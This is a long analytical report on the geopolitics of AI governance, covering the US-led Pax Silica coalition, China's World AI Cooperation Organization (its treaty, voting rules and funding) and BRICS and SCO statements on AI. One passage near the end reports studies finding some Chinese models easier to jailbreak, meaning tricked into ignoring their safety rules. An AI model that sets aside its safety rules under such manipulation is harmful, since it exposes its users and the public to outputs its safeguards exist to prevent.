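American officials base their case mainly on trust. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said at the June summit that Pax Silica exists to keep these technologies "in trusted hands". He argued that partners have to rely on one another because no country controls every part of the supply chain. The official who spoke to Reuters said a country could hardly present itself as a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision.

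The practical worry behind this is that if the United States lets a partner buy chips or share manufacturing know-how, these could reach China through resale, espionage or a poorly guarded data centre. One careless member could undo the others' precautions. The San Francisco Declaration similarly affirms that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all".

But membership of WAICO is a poor measure of this risk. Chips leak through particular companies, ports and data centres, and a state can have weak controls without joining any Chinese organisation. In early 2025 Singapore, which later co-founded Pax Silica, charged three men with fraud over servers that its government suspected of containing restricted Nvidia chips. Inspections and customs checks would catch such cases better than a rule about membership. The United States has also been inconsistent. In December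 2025, days before Pax Silica's launch, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which are more powerful than the H100, to approved customers in China.

The argument about minerals is stronger. China has a near-monopoly on several critical minerals and restricted their export in the tariff war that began in 2025. Chip makers that depend on a single supplier are vulnerable to such restrictions, and a group of countries can pay for alternative mines and refineries more easily than one country can. When India signed the declaration in February, Helberg spoke of friends and allies "forced to choose between their sovereignty and their prosperity", according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026).

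That argument supports having more suppliers, but it does not require those suppliers to leave Chinese-led organisations. It is also hard to reconcile with the draft letter, in which Helberg's own department would have made partners choose.

American officials are also motivated by competition. According to Reuters, Washington hopes that pressing countries to take sides will deprive China of resources in the race to build the most advanced AI. On this view, a partner that works with both sides helps China even if nothing leaks, because it may supply China with minerals, customers or diplomatic support. Competition explains the exclusivity condition better than leakage does, but it is less likely to persuade a government that does not consider itself part of the race.

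### Objections from China and from partners

The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposed politicising trade and technology, and that such moves would hold back AI everywhere. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle". It argued that shutting China out would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' companies of a large market.

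The point about costs is reasonable, since a company that gives up its cheapest supplier usually pays more. The appeal to openness is less convincing from a government that has restricted mineral exports and considered limiting foreigners' access to its leading AI models.

Partners have had more varied objections. In *Pax Silica*, the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, sees the coalition's original composition as a problem for Europe. The Netherlands took part in its own right, because of ASML, while the European Union was only a guest. The institute argues that this suited American strategy, because a divided Europe is easier to handle, and that Europe weakened its own position by having no common chip policy. The EU signed the declaration in June, which met part of this objection. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission said it expected more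 secure supply chains and new opportunities for European business.

Indian debate was partly about the coalition's purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Indian press treated it mainly as a semiconductor group, and that some saw it as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints, the stages of chip production that only a few firms control. The State Department had always presented it as more about AI than chips. The possibility of chokepoints gives a country a reason to join even if the benefits are unclear, because it would rather help control them than be cut off.

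Hosting the coalition's projects can also be unpopular. Focal News, a small local outlet, reported in *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines had protested against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

Kazakhstan objects to having to choose at all. It wants technology from both powers and a say in the rules, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank.

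### Whether the condition can be enforced

The declaration gives the United States no legal means of enforcing the condition. It does not forbid a second membership, and no court or committee could rule on a breach. But because the text is non-binding, the United States is also free to withhold benefits. It never promised any country chips, so it can quietly leave a country out of an investment project or a working group, or delay a licence, without expelling it.

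Licences matter most, because export law binds companies even though the coalition's texts do not bind states. In the dispute over Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, an American export rule achieved more than American requests had. The United States pressed Britain for more than a year to keep Huawei out of its 5G networks, but in January 2020 Britain still allowed it a limited role. In May the Commerce Department cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British security officials then concluded that they could no longer be confident in Huawei's future equipment, and in July the government ordered Huawei's removal from 5G networks by 2027.

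A government told to choose would weigh the value of the American benefits at stake (*B*), the chance that Washington would withdraw them (*p*), and the value of belonging to the Chinese-led WAICO (*W*). Leaving aside pride and any Chinese retaliation, it should give up WAICO membership only if *p* × *B* is greater than *W*. In late 2026 all three were probably small for Kazakhstan. The Pax Silica Fund had produced little, and WAICO's founding agreement had not yet taken effect. If the United States made chip licences conditional on giving up WAICO membership, *B* would rise sharply for any country that wanted to build large data centres.

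Minerals make *p* smaller, because the State Department had welcomed Kazakhstan for its reserves and expelling it would push away a supplier that the coalition was meant to attract. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, ORF America, the US affiliate of an Indian think tank, argues that the United States also needs other governments' support and investment in everything from minerals and chip-making to talent.

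But Washington could expel Kazakhstan from the coalition and still buy its minerals, provided the Kazakh government did not retaliate. Mining companies sell under contracts, and the declaration does not oblige members to sell anything to the United States. Washington would still risk losing influence over who finances new mines and who buys their output, and Chinese companies would be eager to take its place.

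The condition is easiest to enforce on Japan, South Korea and Australia, American allies that already have strong reasons to stay out of a Chinese-led AI organisation. The countries most likely to want both memberships are poorer states or suppliers of raw materials, and Pax Silica has so far given them few benefits they would miss. A strict demand could even push some of them towards Chinese open-weight models.

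Even if it is never carried out, the threat may have deterred some governments that read about the draft letter from joining WAICO, and the membership lists would not show this. But the overlap was already down to one country before Reuters published its story, so the letter cannot explain why it was so small at that point.

The San Francisco Declaration suggests a less confrontational way to get much of the same result. If the United States shares its most sensitive plans only with a small inner group, it can keep Kazakhstan in the wider coalition and share less with it. Washington would not need to forbid a second membership, because it could take that membership into account when deciding whom to invite to the inner group. That group may grow beyond ten, as Focal News reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days.

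## China's path from the Global AI Governance Initiative to the World AI Cooperation Organization

The American draft letter would have made partners choose between Pax Silica and WAICO. China had gone from a statement of principles to WAICO's founding treaty in less than three years. Its complaint about American restrictions hardly changed in that time, but its plan for the institution did. In 2023 China wanted the United Nations to discuss an international body for AI. In 2025 it proposed a separate organisation that would start by drafting guidelines. The organisation that 29 states founded in 2026 puts training and technology first.

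### From principles to a treaty

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports the day before, and the Bletchley summit was two weeks away. The initiative was a short list of principles with no members, budget or staff. Its sovereignty clause, quoted in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026), asks states to "respect other countries' national sovereignty" when they supply AI products and services abroad. This clause applies to every supplier, including China. Another clause opposes drawing ideological lines or "forming exclusive groups" to keep other countries from developing AI. The drafters also criticized technological monopolies and coercive measures, clearly referring to American export controls.

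The same text supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, and in 2024 China did much of its AI diplomacy there. It proposed a General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use AI. Members adopted the resolution by consensus. China also formed a group of interested governments and published a capacity-building plan. *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (李 and 谢, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, gives the foreign ministry's account of these steps.

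Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate organisation in a speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Three days earlier, President Trump had ordered a programme to export American AI packages. China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan on the day of Li's speech. Its 13 points include infrastructure, data, energy use, safety and training, and it relies on existing bodies such as the ITU for technical standards. The plan was not binding, and governments could have carried out most of it without a new organisation.

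China could argue more convincingly that it was excluded from AI governance than from development finance. It could vote in the IMF and the World Bank, but it has never belonged to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, so it could not change their texts as a member. SESEC describes WAICO as oriented towards developing countries and as a counterpart to the Global Partnership.

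However, blocked reform explains WAICO less well than it explains the AIIB, because China was making some progress at the UN. The General Assembly had adopted China's resolution, and a month after Li's speech it set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, although China doesn't control them and they can't make binding rules. WAICO is therefore competitive regime creation mainly in relation to the rich countries' bodies. Its relationship with the UN is harder to classify, because one of its declared tasks is to support the UN's work on AI.

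The organisation's priorities also shifted before it was founded. In July 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later SESEC listed three priorities for the organisation, which did not include drafting guidelines. They were capacity-building, matching countries that need AI applications with suppliers, and helping the UN play a larger role. China may have decided that governments would join more readily for training than for rules, although no official has given that reason. The founding agreement still lets the organisation work on rules.

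### Thirty-eight signatures and one ratification

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, less than a year after Li's proposal. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from its presidential office, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). More than 100 countries were represented at the AI conference that opened there the next day, Magliveras notes, so most of the governments represented in Shanghai left without signing.

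Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July. Ministers signed for Brunei and Togo, while diplomats in China signed for Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 19 August the total had reached 38, according to Stanciuc, citing the South China Morning Post. It is unclear which state was the 38th member. SESEC's list from early August has 37 names, and Chinese officials gave the total of 38 in November without naming the newcomer.

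SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. National population figures add up to only about 40% of the world's people, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of those. The other 36 members together have less than a quarter of the world's population. Bangladesh, Mexico and Nigeria are not among the 37, and none of the 37 belongs to the OECD.

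China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, in the same sitting as laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that ratifying first showed China's sincerity and commitment. He promised to get the organisation operating, with an emphasis on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the briefing, also quotes him on setting up the organisation, a process that was evidently unfinished.

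The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force and had only one when Guo spoke. So far, 37 of the 38 "founding members" have only signed it. A signatory that never ratifies it will have no obligations to the organisation.

### Scope, organs and membership

The agreement covers only civilian AI, according to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis. It therefore leaves out AI in armed conflict, one of the subjects the UN advisory body thought the major initiatives had neglected.

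Within that limit, WAICO is to match supply and demand among its members, build their capacity to use AI, and encourage joint research and open-source development. It is also to cooperate with other organisations and help bring AI governance closer to the UN's work. Its most ambitious function is to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. If members followed through on this, WAICO could become a standards body for a large part of the developing world.

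The organisation's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council holds a plenary session each year and elects a chairperson, taking geographical balance into account, but the agreement does not define the chairperson's powers. The Council can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies. It can also admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer, according to SESEC. A government worried about Washington's reaction could follow the work as an observer without joining.

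Membership is open to all states, and Magliveras found no criteria for it in the text. Membership is not exclusive, so a member of Pax Silica can join without leaving it. States that did not sign as founders need the Council's approval, which makes the organisation a little less open than Chinese officials suggest. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's written notice and must still pay what it owes.

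### How few votes can carry a decision

The Council can meet if two-thirds of all members attend. It first tries to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. Each member has one vote, unlike in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where China's share of the capital gives it a veto over major decisions.

A quorum is two-thirds of the members, rounded up. If only a quorum attends and everyone votes, a contested decision can pass with two-thirds of those votes, again rounded up. Before rounding, that is four-ninths of the membership, or about 44%.

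| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend | "No" votes that block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras gives lower figures of 13 votes for an organisation of 29 members and one vote for an organisation of three. Both figures round down where the rule requires rounding up, since 13 out of 20 is only 65%. His numbers are possible if a member abstains and abstentions do not count as votes, as is usual in international organisations. If one of 20 members present abstained, 13 of the other 19 votes would be enough, and if one of two abstained, the other could decide alone.

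His underlying worry is justified even with the corrected numbers. WAICO can begin work with three members, and any two of them could then adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions. The other 35 signatories would inherit those decisions if they ratified later, and if consensus failed they would need a two-thirds majority to change them. This gives governments that want influence over how WAICO works a reason to ratify early, though those that only want to see whether it succeeds have reason to wait.

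China has no veto under these rules. In a three-member organisation, the other two could outvote it. With 38 members all voting, China would need 12 others to block a proposal, or eight if only 26 attended. It could also try to prevent a meeting, because 13 absences would leave the Council without a quorum. China would have to persuade other members to join it, which may not be difficult for a government that lends to, trades with and trains officials from many of them.

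### Money and obligations

Members pay annual contributions on a scale that the Council sets, based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The UPU has ten classes and an additional one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds this choice of model hard to explain. Almost every state already has a UPU class, so the founders may have chosen the model to avoid negotiating a new scale.

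Larger contributions do not bring more votes, but WAICO may also take money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. However, a Council made up largely of developing countries would have little reason to reject projects that China or a Chinese company offered to fund, and the donor would choose which projects to offer. China also hosts the headquarters. Who runs the Secretariat will therefore matter a good deal, and in August SESEC reported that WAICO was still working out its leadership.

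Members' clearest obligation is to pay the annual contribution. None of the functions that Magliveras lists would let WAICO inspect a developer, license a model or penalise a state that ignored its advice. He thinks the organisation could still produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. That would be unusual, because international organisations can normally bind their members on substantive matters only where the founding treaty gives them that power, and he cites no article that does. A member that disliked a binding rule could also leave after a year.

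WAICO currently has no large benefits of its own to withhold, unlike the trade deal that included TRIPS. China does, and it could offer training places, projects or cheap computing power only to countries that followed WAICO's guidelines. The guidelines would then be hard to refuse, even if they stayed legally voluntary. China has not announced any such condition.

### What China is offering

Xi promised AI training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and a weather-warning system that uses AI, according to CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from a Slovak think tank that studies Asia. In October 2026, China published a progress report on its capacity-building plan. It describes access to technology as the starting point and independent development as the goal. The foreign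 ministry's spokesman went further when presenting the report, saying that every country should have the underlying capability to develop AI on its own, according to 李 and 谢.

The promised projects fall well short of that. A seminar can teach an official how to buy an AI system or draft a law about one, but it does not provide the chips to train a model. China may struggle to supply them, because the United States still restricts China's own access to chips. The UN advisory body counted states that were absent from discussions. WAICO could include those states quite cheaply, but providing the computing power they lack would cost far more.

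Open-weight models are the most valuable part of China's offer. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, argues in CEIAS's collection that China wants these models to become the world's default. They suit countries that care more about cost and access than about slightly better benchmark scores.

But a government can download Kimi K3 without joining WAICO. Membership could help it find a data centre to run the model, adapt the model to local languages and train people to maintain it. The planned matching service could also make it easier to find a supplier. China has by far the strongest AI industry of any member, so Chinese companies would probably win much of that business.

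García Herrero doubts that the companies can afford this strategy indefinitely. A developer that gives its model away cannot charge much for it, since anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Chinese companies are also in a price war that Chinese commentators call *neijuan*, or "involution". If profits stay low, some may have to stop releasing their best models openly, or stop building them.

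Beijing could also end open releases by decree. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed limiting foreign downloads. Other countries would keep the models they already have, because nobody can recall a downloaded file, but the limits would matter more with each new generation of models as the older copies fell behind. WAICO's agreement encourages open-source development, but none of the functions Magliveras lists guarantees members access to any particular model.

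If China restricted downloads but exempted WAICO's members, joining would become much more valuable. WAICO would also become the kind of exclusive group that China's 2023 initiative opposed.

Uncertainty about American policy helps China. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, mentions a brief period when foreign access to Anthropic's models required export licences, as well as reviews of frontier models before release. A government that is unsure whether it will still have access to an American model next year may consider China the more predictable supplier. China would lose much of that advantage if it limited downloads of its models.

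### Voice, influence or an empty shell

WAICO gives developing countries more formal power than the bodies they were left out of. Each has a vote, and contributions depend partly on ability to pay. WAICO focuses mainly on capacity-building, which the UN advisory body listed as a neglected topic.

It is less clear that these countries have had much influence so far. Magliveras calls WAICO a project that China alone devised and has so far carried out. Most members joined after China had already proposed its main purposes and its location in Shanghai. A vote in WAICO also gives them no say over the American companies that build most of the leading models. They would gain real influence over WAICO if its Council chose and funded its own projects, but much less if it mainly endorsed what China offered.

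Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for free expression, thinks China will use WAICO to spread its own approach to governing technology. He argues in CEIAS's collection that China could do this without binding rules, because an institution that trains officials, coordinates research and sets technical standards gradually shapes what governments regard as normal practice. WAICO's members can then promote the same ideas in more influential forums, so WAICO does not have to replace them. Magliveras cites a Carnegie Endowment paper, Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), which similarly suggests that China will use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN.

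Caster's main concern is "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state should govern its own part of the internet. Stanciuc reports that in a July 2026 position paper, China told the UN that countries "have the right to independently choose their paths" in developing digital technology. Caster argues that in practice the principle excuses state control of information and weakens the claim that human rights law should limit what governments do with AI.

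The principle also works against China, because a member free to choose its own path can reject Chinese standards, and WAICO cannot overrule it. Some members, such as Belarus, Cuba and Iran, controlled information tightly long before WAICO existed and needed no persuading. Countries such as Brazil, Kenya and Senegal will be a better test of Caster's argument, which will be stronger if they adopt Chinese standards or change their positions at the UN after joining.

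Blablová expects Chinese influence to come more from products than from documents. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model also adopts that model's built-in limits, technical formats and safety practices. This kind of influence is more plausible than influence through Council votes because it doesn't require anyone's agreement. But it would also happen without WAICO wherever Chinese models were cheap and good enough, so it will be hard to tell how much the organisation adds.

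She is also the most sceptical about what WAICO has done so far. She calls it an "institutionalized container" for AI projects that China was already running with individual countries, and thinks WAICO's vagueness is typical of recent Chinese initiatives. Caster likewise considers China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective for now. Nothing that happened by November contradicts them. China had ratified but was still promising to get the organisation running, and it could have carried out most of the projects linked to WAICO alone.

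That could change quickly, because only two more states need to ratify before the Council can meet. Magliveras warns that a low threshold gets an organisation started but doesn't ensure that it lasts, and that some members may consider leaving if few others join. China could keep a small WAICO running with its own money, but it would do little to show that developing countries support China's approach.

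WAICO could also make AI safer. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety rules, than comparable Western ones. Anyone can run a downloaded model, so these weaknesses spread wherever it is used. If WAICO's members asked for thorough safety tests before adopting a model, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to carry them out, and users in countries outside the organisation would benefit too. The agreement makes safe and trustworthy AI one of WAICO's purposes, but the Council decides whether the organisation does any testing.

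## BRICS and its 2025 statement on AI governance

By August 2026, seven of the ten members of BRICS had signed WAICO's founding agreement. BRICS is a group of emerging economies whose leaders meet every year. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa gave the group its name, and Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the UAE have joined since 2024. Some lists add Saudi Arabia, which was invited in 2023 but has never clearly confirmed that it joined. Another ten countries, including Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Nigeria, are partners, a looser status than membership.

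BRICS is not obviously a bloc on AI. Its members have agreed on a fairly detailed statement, but two of them also belong to Pax Silica, and the group as a whole has not endorsed WAICO. BRICS decides by consensus, so any member can keep a sentence out of a joint text.

### What the leaders agreed in Rio

BRICS leaders adopted their *Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. The statement covers only non-military AI. Brazil chaired the group that year. D'Auria, who reported on the summit for the Brazilian chairmanship, wrote that President Lula warned against AI becoming a privilege of the few.

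The BRICS leaders wanted AI governance to have "the United Nations at its core". Every BRICS member belongs to the UN, and none belongs to the G7 or the OECD. The leaders wrote that fragmentation and duplication of governance efforts "must be avoided at all costs", and that a growing number of initiatives, which they did not name, could worsen existing inequalities. But they accepted "complementary roles" for regional bodies and for forums that include companies and civil society. Most developing countries had no part in writing the BRICS statement, which was itself another governance initiative.

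The BRICS leaders declared that all countries have the right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI", whatever their level of economic development. The word "develop" matters most, because a club that reserved the training of frontier models for its members would violate this right even if it offered everyone else cheap access. But the leaders did not say who must respect the right, or who must help a country that cannot afford to exercise it. They also made no explicit exception for dangerous systems. They said countries should address risks "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", which leaves each government to decide what is too dangerous.

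The leaders came closest to the dispute over chips when they called for cooperation "to facilitate access to AI technology and critical components". Advanced chips are the obvious example of a critical component, but the leaders did not define the term or mention export controls. Their call could also apply to China's restrictions on critical minerals. They were blunter about sanctions in the summit's main text, BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), where they condemned "unilateral coercive measures" that break international law and blamed them for deepening the digital divide.

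The leaders objected to any standard-setting process that keeps smaller companies and developing economies out of a market. A standard can do this by requiring tests or paperwork that only large firms can afford. They wanted public authorities and specialised UN agencies to help draft standards alongside the existing standards organisations. They also defended each country's right to make its own rules while stressing "the importance of avoiding regulatory fragmentation". Countries can do both only if they agree on standards that work under different national laws.

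The last part of the statement deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. The leaders warned that AGI could increase inequality and create new forms of technological dependence if it were "concentrated in the hands of a few actors". They were worried about who would own AGI rather than about people losing control of it. They asked for ethical research and responsible deployment, and hoped that AGI would speed up growth in developing countries, but they proposed neither a limit on building it nor a way of sharing it. Chinese companies could also be among the "few actors", so Brazil or India could quote the warning to China as well as to the United States.

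### Few promises

The statement consists mostly of principles and wishes. The leaders "encourage" open-source development and "underline" cooperation on access, but no government, including China's, promised to sell chips, lend computing power, publish a model or put money into a common fund.

The clearest commitments are diplomatic. The members said they would seek a common position, help launch the UN's planned scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, and promote their guidelines together in other international forums. They set no deadlines and assigned no one to monitor whether the commitments were met.

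BRICS members have partly followed through. The UN General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, but by consensus, so BRICS support was not decisive. In September the group's foreign ministers met in New York and again called for AI governance under the UN, with a meaningful role for developing countries, as SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025) reports. The ministers also looked forward to helping developing countries build AI skills, but announced no programme to do so.

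### A study group, a centre and a bank

BRICS also has a few bodies that could turn these texts into projects. In August 2023 Xi Jinping announced that the members had agreed to start an AI study group within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, a set of national research centres. He wanted the group to help develop governance frameworks and standards with broad support. At the Kazan summit in October 2024, he said China had recently set up a China-BRICS centre for AI development and cooperation. Neither body can bind the members, and the other members were free to use or ignore the centre.

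The New Development Bank has more resources. The five original members opened it in Shanghai in 2015 with equal shares, so China has no veto there, unlike in the AIIB. India, Egypt and the UAE, the three BRICS members outside WAICO, all belong to it. The bank's lending includes digital infrastructure, and in Rio the leaders mentioned development banks as a way to help poorer countries adopt and develop AI.

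A loan from the New Development Bank can pay for a data centre, but not for chips under an export ban. The bank also has to keep the confidence of international investors. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it put new business in Russia on hold, even though Russia was a founder with as many votes as China. Founding the bank did not settle the older grievance over IMF quotas. Ten years after it opened, BRICS leaders in Rio were still pressing the IMF to realign them.

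### The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) is a security and economic group led by China and Russia. China, India, Iran and Russia belong to both the SCO and BRICS. On 1 September 2025, at a summit in Tianjin, leaders of SCO members issued a separate declaration on AI. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* gives an English translation. The declaration names Belarus, China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, which are all the SCO members except India.

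The nine supported a central role for the UN, as the BRICS leaders had. They also agreed to connect their AI infrastructure, expand exchanges between universities and support one another's investment projects through the SCO's association of banks. Cooperation on infrastructure and investment is partly voluntary.

In the declaration, the nine said they would strengthen coordination of "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards". WAICO's later founding agreement gives it the same three subjects to coordinate, in very similar wording, and at least six of the nine have since signed that agreement. The declaration welcomes several earlier Chinese and Russian AI initiatives but does not mention WAICO, which China had proposed five weeks before.

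India had apparently accepted some of the same ideas in a less specific form. The summit's general declaration says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it supports carrying out an AI cooperation plan that the SCO drew up in Chengdu that June. It only takes note of a proposal for a permanent SCO mechanism on AI.

### Avoiding duplication, then founding WAICO

Premier Li Qiang represented China in Rio, where the leaders agreed that duplication must always be avoided. Twenty days later, in Shanghai, he proposed the organisation that became WAICO.

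China says WAICO supports the UN rather than competing with it, and the founding agreement does give WAICO that task. The Rio statement's wording on complementary frameworks slightly supports this position, but it refers to regional bodies and multi-stakeholder forums, whereas WAICO is a global organisation of states.

This answer is most convincing on training and technology. The UN's panel is meant to assess evidence and its dialogue is meant for governments to talk, so neither will find a supplier for a health ministry that wants to use AI. The overlap is harder to deny on rules and standards. If WAICO coordinated its members' governance rules, it would do some of what the BRICS leaders wanted the UN to do. China could also have asked the group of interested governments it had formed at the UN to set up a fund or programme there.

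Other BRICS members also read the clause loosely. In practice, they seem to have opposed duplication by outside institutions more than by their own. Brazil, which had chaired the summit that produced the clause, signed the WAICO agreement a year later, as did South Africa. India did not sign, but it organised its own large AI summit in February 2026, also outside the UN. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that summit in Rio, in the same speech where he called the new statement "a positive step", according to PMIndia's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*.

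### India's year in the chair

India chaired BRICS in 2026, and war in the Middle East made joint texts difficult for much of the year. *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) reports that foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May but could not agree on a joint statement because they were divided over the war in Iran. India issued a chair's statement instead. Its section on AI called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). The ministers' dispute was not about AI, but a group that cannot always agree on a statement will struggle to act together on any issue.

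In September, however, the leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration by consensus after negotiations over differences between Iran and the UAE, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026). Webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) reports that in the 140-paragraph declaration, the leaders committed to implementing the Rio statement and called for better access to AI resources, trustworthy technology and lower energy use.

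They also wanted their patent and copyright offices to cooperate on AI, and they supported fair payment to rights holders in a passage that also covered the use of protected works in AI training. They noted a plan for a BRICS centre on smart electricity grids and welcomed a discussion paper on AI and the green economy. Some of this may be useful to officials who work on grids or copyright, but it adds little on who should govern AI.

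Xi proposed a BRICS community for open-source AI, in which members would cooperate on developing and applying large language models. He also offered seminars and training courses and invited BRICS countries to join WAICO. The joint declaration did not explicitly endorse these proposals, according to BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S.*, which summarises a Japan Times story. The same summary mentions official Chinese commentary suggesting that China should restrict access to the most powerful features of its models. Such restrictions would leave the proposed community with less to share.

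In the declaration, the leaders congratulated the host, India, on its AI summit but only acknowledged the Shanghai conference that had opened the day after WAICO's signing ceremony. The difference may be ordinary courtesy to a host, but India was also outside WAICO and could have blocked any endorsement of it.

Chinese coverage was more enthusiastic about Xi's proposals than about the joint text. *Xi concludes India visit with five initiatives for greater BRICS co-op* (Xie, Zhang and Xian, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, presented AI as the first of his five initiatives and quoted experts who praised the package. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (朱, 2026) covered the declaration's treatment of AI in one sentence.

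### Where the members stand

The table lists each member's choices alongside the UN advisory body's 2024 count of seven AI initiatives. It leaves out Saudi Arabia because the country's BRICS membership is unclear.

| BRICS member | Joined any of the seven initiatives by 2024 | Signed WAICO by August 2026 | Signed the Pax Silica Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russia | Yes | Yes | No |
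| India | Yes | No | February 2026 |
| China | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Africa | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egypt | Yes | No | No known signature |
| Ethiopia | No | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Iran | No | Yes | No |
| UAE | Yes | No | January 2026 |

Ethiopia and Iran were the only BRICS members among the 118 states that had joined none of the seven. BRICS speaks for excluded countries, but most of its members had joined at least one, and the G20 alone included six of them. These members can object to how little influence they had, which is a different complaint from having been left out entirely.

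BRICS members are split between the two texts. None had signed both, and Egypt has apparently joined neither side. Among the partner countries, Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan and Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement, while Nigeria did not. Kazakhstan also joined Pax Silica.

### Was BRICS the seedbed of WAICO?

In July 2026 the commentator Sytnik described BRICS as the seedbed of WAICO. Membership figures give this view some support. Seven of the ten BRICS members (70%) had signed the WAICO agreement by August, compared with 30 of the UN's other 183 members (16%). The Rio statement and the WAICO agreement also both favour open-source development, help with skills and a central role for the UN.

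But "seedbed" suggests a larger role than BRICS played. Most of those ideas were already in China's 2023 initiative, nearly two years before Rio. Several members also had their own reasons to work with China on AI. Russia and Iran are under American sanctions and can buy very few advanced chips legally, and they would probably have signed even if BRICS had never existed. Of the first 37 signatories, 30 were not members of BRICS. BRICS was still a good place for China to look for support, and the Rio statement gave China language that other governments had already accepted.

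The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion article, notes that many BRICS countries had joined WAICO and warns that India could become isolated by staying out. The New Delhi summit does not support this warning so far. India hosted the summit, secured a declaration by consensus and was congratulated on its own AI summit, while China's main AI proposals received no explicit endorsement.

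India's distance is therefore better evidence of what BRICS can do than the seven signatures are, because the members who signed the WAICO agreement did so as individual governments and needed no common BRICS decision. When China wanted the group's backing, it needed India, Egypt and the UAE as well. A 2026 Fudan University report on BRICS cooperation on AI lists other differences among the members, including how they regulate AI, how much they depend on Western technology and what they mean by digital sovereignty. A government whose data centres run on American chips has more to lose from a dispute with the United States than one that already cannot buy them.

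BRICS members share a bargaining position on AI but do not act as a bloc. They can jointly ask for UN leadership and wider access because those demands don't require them to give anything up. They split when they have to choose a supplier or an organisation.

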